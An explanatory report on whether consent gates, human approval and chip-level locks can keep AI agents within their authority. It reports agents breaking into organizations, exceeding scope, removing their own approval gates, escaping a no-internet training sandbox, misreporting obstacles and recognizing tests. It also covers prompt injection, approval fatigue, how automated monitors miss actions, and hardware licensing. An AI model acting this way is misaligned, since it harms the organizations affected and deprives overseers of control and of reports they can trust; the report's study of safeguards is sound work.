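Other organizations learned of breaches even later. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during tests that went back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face attack and has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported in late October. Nobody can stop the agent or change passwords in response to a breach until someone notices it.

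The Hugging Face attack also offers some evidence of restraint. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. About 500 did not, even though the agents had built their own message board, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes. Many may have stayed out because of their disposition, but an agent can also stay out because it is busy with something else, so the total does not show how many refused.

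### Giving up too soon and going too far

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that internal tests found more deceptive behavior than in the earlier model. Neither article reports how often these behaviors occurred.

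Overstepping and incomplete reporting make each other worse. A user who relies only on instructions often learns what the agent did from the agent's own summary. If the agent oversteps and the summary omits it, the user has no reason to look further.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect. It was less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

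Suppose an agent is buying a compressor for the dental practice and the supplier's website returns an error. A useful agent tries again or finds another supplier, and one that gives up at once is not worth paying for. Now suppose the manager has not approved the payment. An agent whose training rewards finished purchases may treat the missing approval as one more obstacle, and the card on file at the supplier's website as a way around it. The agent has to persist in the first case and stop in the second, so training it simply to persist more, or to stop more, will make its behavior worse in one of them.

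For the same reason, a developer should measure both how often an agent stops unnecessarily and how often it continues when it should have stopped. An agent that abandons every task would never exceed its scope, much as Uchibeke's gate stopped every attack when its limit was zero dollars.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to the system card, OpenAI's published safety results, the model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the card and argues that similar scores amount to falling behind, because he expects the challenge to grow and the tests to become more misleading over time. His argument is plausible, especially since GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs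 of recognizing tests, but it can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

### Has training made agents more obedient?

Serious breaches appear to be rare across all of a developer's testing. Anthropic searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the search flagged. The review found the four serious incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The search could easily miss an agent that exceeded its authority without going online, for example by deleting a colleague's files. The review also relied on one of Anthropic's own models to judge the others.

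OpenAI reports improvement from one model to the next. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of whether a model exceeds its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without additional safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026). OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or circumvent controls in realistic browsing and office settings. In a third test, it simulated 54,218 of its own coding tasks and counted the more serious flags for misconduct; Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the totals.

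| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scope test, based on the Hugging Face attack | 48% exceeded scope | 0% exceeded scope |
| OpenAI's 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 serious flags | 34 serious flags |
| AISI's simulated hacking exercise | 6.3% of runs with an attack | 29.2% of runs with an attack |

GPT-6 Astra is the safer model in the first two rows but the more dangerous one in the third. The tests may have measured different situations. AISI's scenarios usually began after a long series of failures, and an agent that has learned to respect its limits in one kind of task may not respect them in another. The results may also be distorted because the agents recognized the tests. An agent that notices a safety test may behave better than usual, while one that notices that a victim is fake may be more likely to attack. OpenAI lists awareness of evaluation as a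 limit on what its results show. Most likely, training did improve compliance in the settings OpenAI measured, but that improvement is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a new setting.

GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks, or about one in 1,600, roughly half the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at this low rate, a large company that gave it 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six serious flags a day. In one flagged case, the agent enabled every available action, turned off the approval required for each one, and then set up an automated job. Because an agent can remove its own gate in this way, it should not control the gate's settings.

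### When an instruction is enough

OpenAI's response to its own incidents suggests that it does not yet trust its models to follow instructions without a technical barrier. OpenAI says it held back a large training run after the Hugging Face attack and restarted it on August 28. In September, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on October 1 but is keeping the models off the internet during training until it considers its safeguards adequate. Business Standard reported that the company gave the state of alignment research as one of its reasons.

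The barrier also had gaps. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication, and agents it assigned to look for weaknesses found some in almost all of these services. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. A company whose barriers have gaps benefits from agents that are disinclined to test them, so it makes sense to keep improving agents' dispositions even where technical gates exist.

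Instructions are a reasonable way to tell an agent what its user wants, and they work much better when they state that anything not listed is forbidden. The evidence does not support relying on them when the agent has no permitted way left to finish a task, or relying on the agent to recognize valid consent and report its own breaches. Whether an instruction is enough depends on how much harm a breach would do. The dental practice can reasonably rely on telling its agent to check before switching to a new brand of gloves, because it can return the wrong ones. If the agent can send patients' records outside the practice, an instruction that fails even once in 1,600 tasks is not enough, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

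## Does human approval work as a check?

A gate can hold the dental practice's payment until the manager taps "approve", but she may do so without reading the request. Human approval works reasonably well when the approver gets few requests and can see what each one would do. It works badly when one person answers dozens of similar prompts while trying to get other work done, as is common with coding agents.

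Approval fatigue is the loss of attention as requests accumulate, until the person approves them out of habit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposals without looking for evidence against them, and it can affect even the first request of the day. *Michael is better than Mehmet* distinguishes omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from commission errors, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. A manager who pays the wrong account because her agent proposed the payment has made a commission error.

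### Evidence from before AI agents

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine, before AI agents came into use. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

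The percentages don't carry over directly to practice, because the suggestions didn't come from a real product and the researchers chose the error rate. But according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's mistakes when it is usually reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. A programmer supervising a coding agent late in the afternoon may well face all three conditions.

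### Experiments with AI agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports a test of whether people reject dangerous commands when asked for approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

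The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when they have something to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer. Even so, the rate is so low that the testers would have to be several times more careful on their own projects for the prompt to be a reliable check.

Part of the problem is that an approval prompt may not show what the reviewer needs to judge the request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A document misleads the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file and then asking to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

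They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided them among four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
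| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, though it took longer to read and reviewers found the work harder. The difference between the last two rows is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate is also compatible with no effect. Reviewers in practice would probably do worse than those in the study, because twelve decisions are too few to tire anyone much and having half the requests be harmful gave participants good reason to stay alert. Many products also show less information than the best of these prompts did. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of Manus, another agent, asked users to allow an action without giving any context.

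### How often users approve, and when they stop being asked

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97%. It infers that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were harmful. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence.

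Users also switch the prompts off, and do so more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 18, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. In August, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts off. About 48% of active users of the command-line version had set standing rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command. These rules replace a series of approvals with one very broad grant, which fits Michael and Roesner's warning that people grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

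Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic thinks this is because they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be partly right, but the most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent needed missing information or corrections (32%) and that it was slow or doing too much (17%). The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many unauthorized actions people catch.

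All of these figures come from one company's product, but damage reports are consistent with them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80, the user had allowed all actions in advance. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to support a decision. Since the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they can't show how risky it is to turn approval off.

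### Automated reviewers

Anthropic responded with an automatic reviewer called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans on August 14, 2026. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged actions.

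Its miss rate depends heavily on the test. In the March results, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the August experiment, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers missed 86.4%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases found a miss rate of 81%, partly because many risky changes never reached the reviewer.

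Ambiguity matters so much because the reviewer usually recognizes that an action is dangerous but misjudges whether the user consented to it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had treated something the user said as permission for more than it covered. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorize overwriting the project's history. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it took a stock message as permission to attack.

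Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Ten harmful requests in 10,000

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, and that a reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. The reviewer stops 9 harmful requests and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so the share of refusals that are justified is

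9 / (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8%.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to the March figures for Anthropic's reviewer, again assuming 10 harmful requests in 10,000. It combines rates from two sets of cases, so the results are rough.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly stops 5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Anthropic's first stage alone (catches 93.4%, wrongly stops 8.5%) | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% |
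| Both stages together (catches 83%, wrongly stops 0.4%) | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

If each refusal takes someone five minutes to sort out, the reviewer in the first row creates about 42 hours of work, or nearly five hours for each harmful action it stops. Anthropic's full system creates about four hours of work but lets through 0.7 more harmful actions on average. The stricter reviewer is therefore worth using only if the damage from a typical harmful action would exceed the value of about 55 hours of work. A leak of patients' records could easily do that much damage, but a wrongly formatted file would not.

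False alarms may do more harm by reducing a person's attention than by taking up her time. Someone who handles the 509 refusals sees about 55 false alarms for every real one and learns that the automated reviewer's refusals are usually wrong. If she became as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and upheld only 14% of the justified refusals, she would stop about one of the nine harmful actions and release the other eight. This is probably too pessimistic, because a warning gives her a reason to look that an ordinary prompt does not. But a company that measures only the automated reviewer will not detect the harmful actions she releases.

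### Asking about fewer actions

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or involves a lot of money. In February, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the approver would be asked about only 80 of every 10,000 requests. If all ten harmful requests were among those 80, one in eight should be refused, and the approver would have a reason to read each one. But this approach will miss some harmful actions, such as a series of small payments that together exceed the limit.

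*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable at first and then tires. When fatigue set in after 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw every request, compared with 42% if she saw 64% of requests. The simulation uses no human data, and the benefit of sending fewer requests follows from its assumption about fatigue. It does show that the ideal number of requests depends on how many the reviewer can handle, which a company could measure.

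Letting users choose which actions need their approval may not help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. They saw fewer prompts than people who had to approve every action (10.9 on average instead of 18), but approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% in the other group.

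The comparison is imperfect because the first group saw only the requests their own rules sent them, and Yan added some people to that group without random assignment. Also, not every approval in the study was a mistake. Among people asked about every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad to have it call. An account holder has the right to approve something she didn't originally ask for, so approval has failed as a check only if she would have refused had she understood the request.

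### Approving a plan

Some systems ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans. It doesn't show that they catch harmful ones, since a programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another method.

A plan also can't include what the agent will read while carrying it out. The user in the auditor example could have approved a good plan before the agent came across the misleading document. Plan approval therefore protects her only if the gate compares each later action with the plan and requires her approval again when they differ. For that comparison to work, the plan must be as specific as the manager's approval of the compressor payment.

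### A second approver

Two people looking at the same screen tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring both to approve a command probably adds less protection than two independent checks would. If each person independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25%. In a flight-simulation study from before AI agents, crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone, according to *Check the box!*.

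In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and people blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a person would have blocked 943 (89.6%). A second approver is more useful against dishonesty or a stolen phone, because a dishonest approver or a thief would still need another person's consent.

### Test requests and deadlines

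An organization can measure vigilance by planting harmless test requests that a careful approver should refuse, as Anthropic did. Asking people how careful they are isn't a reliable substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers checked an agent's code, some of which contained defects that the supplied tests didn't reveal. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix such a defect.

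Tests might also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came directly after a task with an obvious failure, the programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These samples are small, but if attention fades that quickly, the tests would have to be frequent. At one test for every 20 real requests, 10,000 requests would mean 500 tests, about as many interruptions as the false alarms in the earlier example. Occasional tests make more sense for finding out which approvers have stopped reading.

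If requests expire, a fail-closed gate refuses any that the manager doesn't reach in time, so an old request can't go through after circumstances have changed. But expiry doesn't make her read more carefully, and a short deadline may make her read less carefully. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to paying less attention when rushing. The agent may also keep resubmitting requests, so the gate should limit repeats. Anthropic's auto mode stops after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and hands the decision to the user, or ends the task if no user is available.

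### Approval as accountability

Human approval may be worth requiring even if it rarely changes the outcome. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a bank may still need a human checkpoint for audit or accountability, provided it can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. But oversight can be expensive, and he cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that it made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

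His argument has some force, because a customer who loses money needs to know who authorized the payment. Accountability may also improve the decision. *Check the box!* reports that in flight simulations that predate AI agents, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

It is unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision she had no real chance to make. An employee with 16 seconds and a one-line description can't answer for what the agent did, and her signature may shift blame away from the manager who gave her too many requests. If the organization only needs a record, it can name an owner for each permission grant and keep the gate's signed log, which takes much less work. The agent shouldn't write that record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that took an action may also write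 the explanation used to justify it.

### When agents act faster than people can read

With the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds per request. At that rate, one person working without a break can handle about 108 requests an hour. Ten agents that each make one request a minute would need five or six people. The Hugging Face incident involved 1,200 agents, which would keep about 66 people busy if each agent made one request every ten minutes.

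When there are more requests than people can read, the agents wait, the requests lapse, or somebody approves them unread. Companies buy agents for their speed, so they will be tempted to approve requests unread. Human involvement already seems to decline as tasks get more complex. Anthropic's February analysis found some sign of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and the company considers these estimates upper bounds.

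Anthropic concludes that governments should not require a person to approve every action, since this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. It prefers that people be able to monitor an agent and intervene. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on fatigue supports its case against approving every action. Monitoring is a poor substitute for a gate when an action is quick and irreversible, such as a payment, because the action is complete before a person notices it.

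The number of agents should therefore depend on how many requests their approvers can read. Fixed rules can settle the clear cases, and an automated reviewer can refuse additional requests. If the dental practice's manager can read 50 requests a day carefully and 200 still need her consent, the other 150 should wait or lapse, or the practice should run fewer agents.

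## Can the need for consent be built into hardware?

Hardware can make a device useless to anyone who lacks a code or a signed license. The United States has locked nuclear weapons in this way since the early 1960s, and researchers have proposed similar locks for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. A company can replace a software gate it no longer wants, but a lock in the chip would be much harder to remove. However, such a lock can control only how much a chip computes and which programs it runs, so it can't assess each action an agent takes.

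### The lock on a nuclear weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without entering the right code. By 1960, the United States had stationed many weapons in allied European countries that partly controlled them. American officials considered some of these allies potentially unstable and feared that Soviet troops might capture weapons in West Germany early in a war. Some also worried about American generals. Horace Wade later recalled that the head of Strategic Air Command, under whom he served, could have launched the force himself under certain conditions.

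In June 1962, President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered PALs for all US nuclear weapons in Europe. The armed forces had resisted the idea for years because they didn't want to lose their independence and feared that a faulty lock would disable a weapon in a crisis. The rest of the arsenal followed slowly, and the Navy finished fitting its weapons only in 1996 or 1997.

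The first PALs were little more than combination locks, some of which blocked a circuit the weapon needed. Newer ones encrypt the settings for firing the weapon, so a thief who removes the lock still lacks them.

A lock with a short code also has to limit the number of tries. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so someone who tried one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. If the weapon locked after, for example, ten wrong tries (the details are secret), he would have one chance in 1,000 of guessing the code, or one in 100 billion with the 12-digit code of the latest type. After too many failures, the latest type disables the weapon. Some weapons also respond to tampering by wrecking themselves without a nuclear explosion.

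The two-person rule guards against a single officer who goes rogue or makes a mistake. In a Minuteman missile crew, two officers compare the launch order with a code in a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks. They then turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another launch center must do the same. But the president can order a launch alone, and the procedure tests only whether the order is authentic, not whether it is sane. A signed software approval has the same limitation, because the signature shows who consented but not whether the consent was wise.

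Ukraine's experience shows that a state can possess a weapon without being able to use it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but Russia controlled the electronic locks and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to have the weapons destroyed, so the case is weaker evidence that the locks would have held against a state with years to try to bypass them.

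### Always and never

A nuclear command wants weapons that always work when the president authorizes their use and never work otherwise. Most measures that prevent unauthorized use also make authorized use less reliable. If a launch depends on four separate steps and each works 99% of the time, an authorized launch will succeed only about 96% of the time. An enemy could also prevent a reply by destroying Washington and killing everyone able to authorize one.

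Presidents dealt with this last danger through pre-delegation, which means authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. In 1957, President Eisenhower secretly issued instructions that gave some commanders standing permission to use them if they couldn't reach him.

The grant was an exception meant for nuclear war, but in practice it also applied on ordinary days when the radio didn't work. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon consultant, described how communications between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of each day. During those hours, the commander in Hawaii, Admiral Harry Felt, had authority to use nuclear weapons. Felt had passed similar authority down to commanders of ships and bases that regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

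President Kennedy left the instructions in place during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the public got official confirmation only in 1998. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that pre-delegation may frustrate an enemy's plan for a first strike but raises the risk of unauthorized use or of a mistake by someone confused in battle. Bruce Blair, a nuclear security expert and former Minuteman launch officer, said that President Clinton quietly reduced pre-delegation around 1993 but left the codes with the military.

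Blair also said that Strategic Air Command set all the Minuteman codes to 00000000 because it feared it might not receive them in time. According to him, crews had to confirm this combination as part of the launch checklist until 1977. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014 that the Air Force disputed his account, telling the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

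The denial may mean that the code was never eight zeros, or only that no crew ever entered the zeros to launch a missile, which Blair never claimed. His account is specific and he had worked with the missiles, but it rests largely on his own word. If he was right, the locks worked for years but gave no protection against the crews, because every crew knew the code.

### A license that runs out

Offline licensing would apply a similar lock to AI chips. The chip runs only while it holds a license that a regulator has signed for a set amount of computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares these licenses to temporary passwords. The scheme is "offline" because the chip checks the license itself, without a network connection.

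A remote shutdown command would be simpler, but the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that an expiring license is the only reliable off-switch. The owner can't forge a renewal, and the chip shuts off if a renewal is blocked, so the lock is fail-closed.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version. Each license is a small file that lists the chip it is for, its own serial number, and how many clock cycles it allows. (A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's work.) The regulator signs the license with a private key that nobody else has. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, contains a matching public key that can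 check signatures but can't create them.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. If chip 812 runs at a billion cycles per second, the license lasts a million seconds, or about 11.6 days of continuous running. The chip last used license 41, and its owner now has license 42.

| Event | What the chip checks | Result | Trillion cycles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip starts without a new license | It finds no unused license | It refuses to compute | 0 |
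| The owner loads license 42 | The signature is valid, the license names chip 812, and 42 is higher than 41 | It records number 42 and starts work | 1,000 |
| The chip has run for five days | The allowance is above zero | It continues | 568 |
| The chip has run for 11.6 days | The allowance has reached zero | It halts | 0 |
| The owner loads license 42 again | 42 is not higher than 42 | It refuses | 0 |
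| The owner loads license 43, which is for chip 813 | The chip number is wrong | It refuses | 0 |
| The owner loads license 43 for chip 812 | Everything matches | It starts work again | 1,000 |

If the regulator stops issuing licenses, the chip can still run for

t = (r + nL) / f

seconds, where r is the number of cycles left on the current license, n the number of unused licenses the owner has saved, L the cycles on each of them, and f the chip's speed in cycles per second. On day five, with two licenses saved, chip 812 could run for almost 30 more days. To limit this, Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that an owner has used his old licenses before they issue new ones.

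The choice of L brings back the conflict between always and never. A small license lets the regulator stop a dangerous project quickly, but it also means a short network failure could stop a hospital's computers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends licenses that last long enough, perhaps several days, for people to restore communications or deliver licenses another way. In the simplest version of the 2024 design, an owner who turns off a chip also loses the rest of its license. If chip 812 lost power on day five, its owner would lose 568 trillion cycles.

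### A second processor beside the chip

A license of this kind only turns a chip on or off. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would enforce more detailed rules. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, all data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through a small "guarantee processor", which can block an operation that would break a rule. Both are inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys and may also destroy the AI chip.

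The guarantee processor resembles Anderson's reference monitor and should be small for the same reason. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it could be simpler and easier to audit than the AI chip, and its maker could publish the design without revealing the chip's trade secrets.

Suppose several governments agree that nobody may use more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model without their consent. Three groups of chips work on one model and contribute 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its chip's results, and the receipts add up to 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the developer starts another stage of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the processors stop it when the total reaches the limit. They let it resume only when they receive a license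 signed by the governments for this training run. The governments would not need to see the model or its data.

The rules can change over time. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring each device to install an update perhaps every three months and blocking the device if its owner doesn't install it. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could have the power to write these updates. Owners could also commit to a rule that even they could not remove for a fixed period. This would solve the shopkeeper's problem from the first section, since her lender could rely on a promise that she can't cancel by letter.

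### What the hardware can recognize

A chip can count operations, compare numbers and check signatures. It can also block any program that lacks an approved signature. These abilities are well suited to enforcing rules about large training runs or approved software.

The chip that runs a model cannot apply a rule about emails, because nothing in its arithmetic marks a recipient as permitted. The chip performs the same kinds of multiplication when the dental practice's agent writes to a glove supplier as when it writes a message that reveals patients' names. The chip's output is a string of numbers that another computer, possibly in another country, turns into text and sends.

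Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of an AI system that searches software for security weaknesses. The chip does the same work whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them, because the difference lies in what the user does with the results. They consider such distinctions enforceable only where the computation differs.

A compute budget doesn't help much either. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes to govern deployed agents through signed budgets, which must be in units that hardware can meter, such as operations, running time or tool calls. But if writing an email takes ten seconds of a chip's time, the license for chip 812 covers 100,000 emails and doesn't forbid any particular one. A limit of ten tool calls a day would reduce the damage an agent could do, but one of those ten could still send the patients' records.

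PALs avoid this difficulty because the lock is in the device that performs the gated action. A nuclear weapon does one dangerous thing, inside the weapon itself, whereas an AI chip does general arithmetic whose effects occur elsewhere, such as in a bank or a mailbox. For an agent's actions, the closer equivalent of a PAL is a lock where the effects occur, such as the bank's refusal to release money without the manager's signature.

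Hardware could still protect the software gate. Uchibeke had to assume that the larger program around a model always calls the gate before an action. Petrie and colleagues describe what they call controlled deployment, in which the developer encrypts a model so that only approved devices can run it, and only together with specified safeguards. If a gate is one of the safeguards, an operator can't simply remove it. Some permission rules for agents would then also bind their operators. This works only if the model never leaves the approved devices in readable form, and only for actions that pass through the gate, and it doesn't ensure that the gate's rules are good.

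### Chips already sold

Building a lock into future chips would not affect the chips already in data centers. Petrie says many of these could get offline licensing through a firmware update. Nvidia's public description of its H100, a widely used AI chip, suggests that the chip already has the most important security features. It starts only with firmware that passes an authenticity check, and it can block a return to an older version. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a company could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, though he stressed that outsiders know little about the chip's internal details.

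Getting owners to install the update would be harder. Petrie suggests requiring it by law or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives could work on a large cloud company, but they mean little to a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose and can keep his chips running on the old firmware.

Petrie and colleagues concede that determined people will always find some chips without the guarantees, so they expect FlexHEG to govern only the projects that need the most computing power. That limit is reasonable for rules about training the largest models, but it is a more serious gap for rules about agents, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

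### Tampering and flaws

Soldiers guard nuclear weapons, but an AI chip sits in a building owned by the company or state it is supposed to restrain. Hardware security modules are devices built to protect secret keys, and one security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had broken the protections of every one they had obtained. This is only one expert's recollection, but an AI chip would probably be harder to secure, since its maker also has to compete on speed and price.

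Petrie's later design spreads the lock across the chip to make tampering impractical. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each check for a valid license and control a small function that the chip needs. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging those functions. Each block needs at most about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need up to about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. That budget allows at most about $100,000 per chip, so the lock would succeed if unlocking each chip cost more than that. It would fail if someone found a cheap method that worked on all of them.

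Others set a lower standard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports firmware locks as a way to reduce the number of working chips smugglers can obtain, and doesn't expect them to be perfect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware should reliably reveal tampering, as seals do for nuclear inspectors, even if it can't prevent it. Both positions are sensible, but a state willing to be caught could still unlock its chips, and the authority would have to respond by other means.

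A programming mistake may be easier to exploit than a physical weakness. If the manufacturer releases one faulty firmware version, an owner could keep it and avoid every later correction. Forced updates would solve this, and a public reward for reporting flaws would help find them early. But forced updates would also let whoever controls them impose new rules on every chip.

### Who holds the signing key

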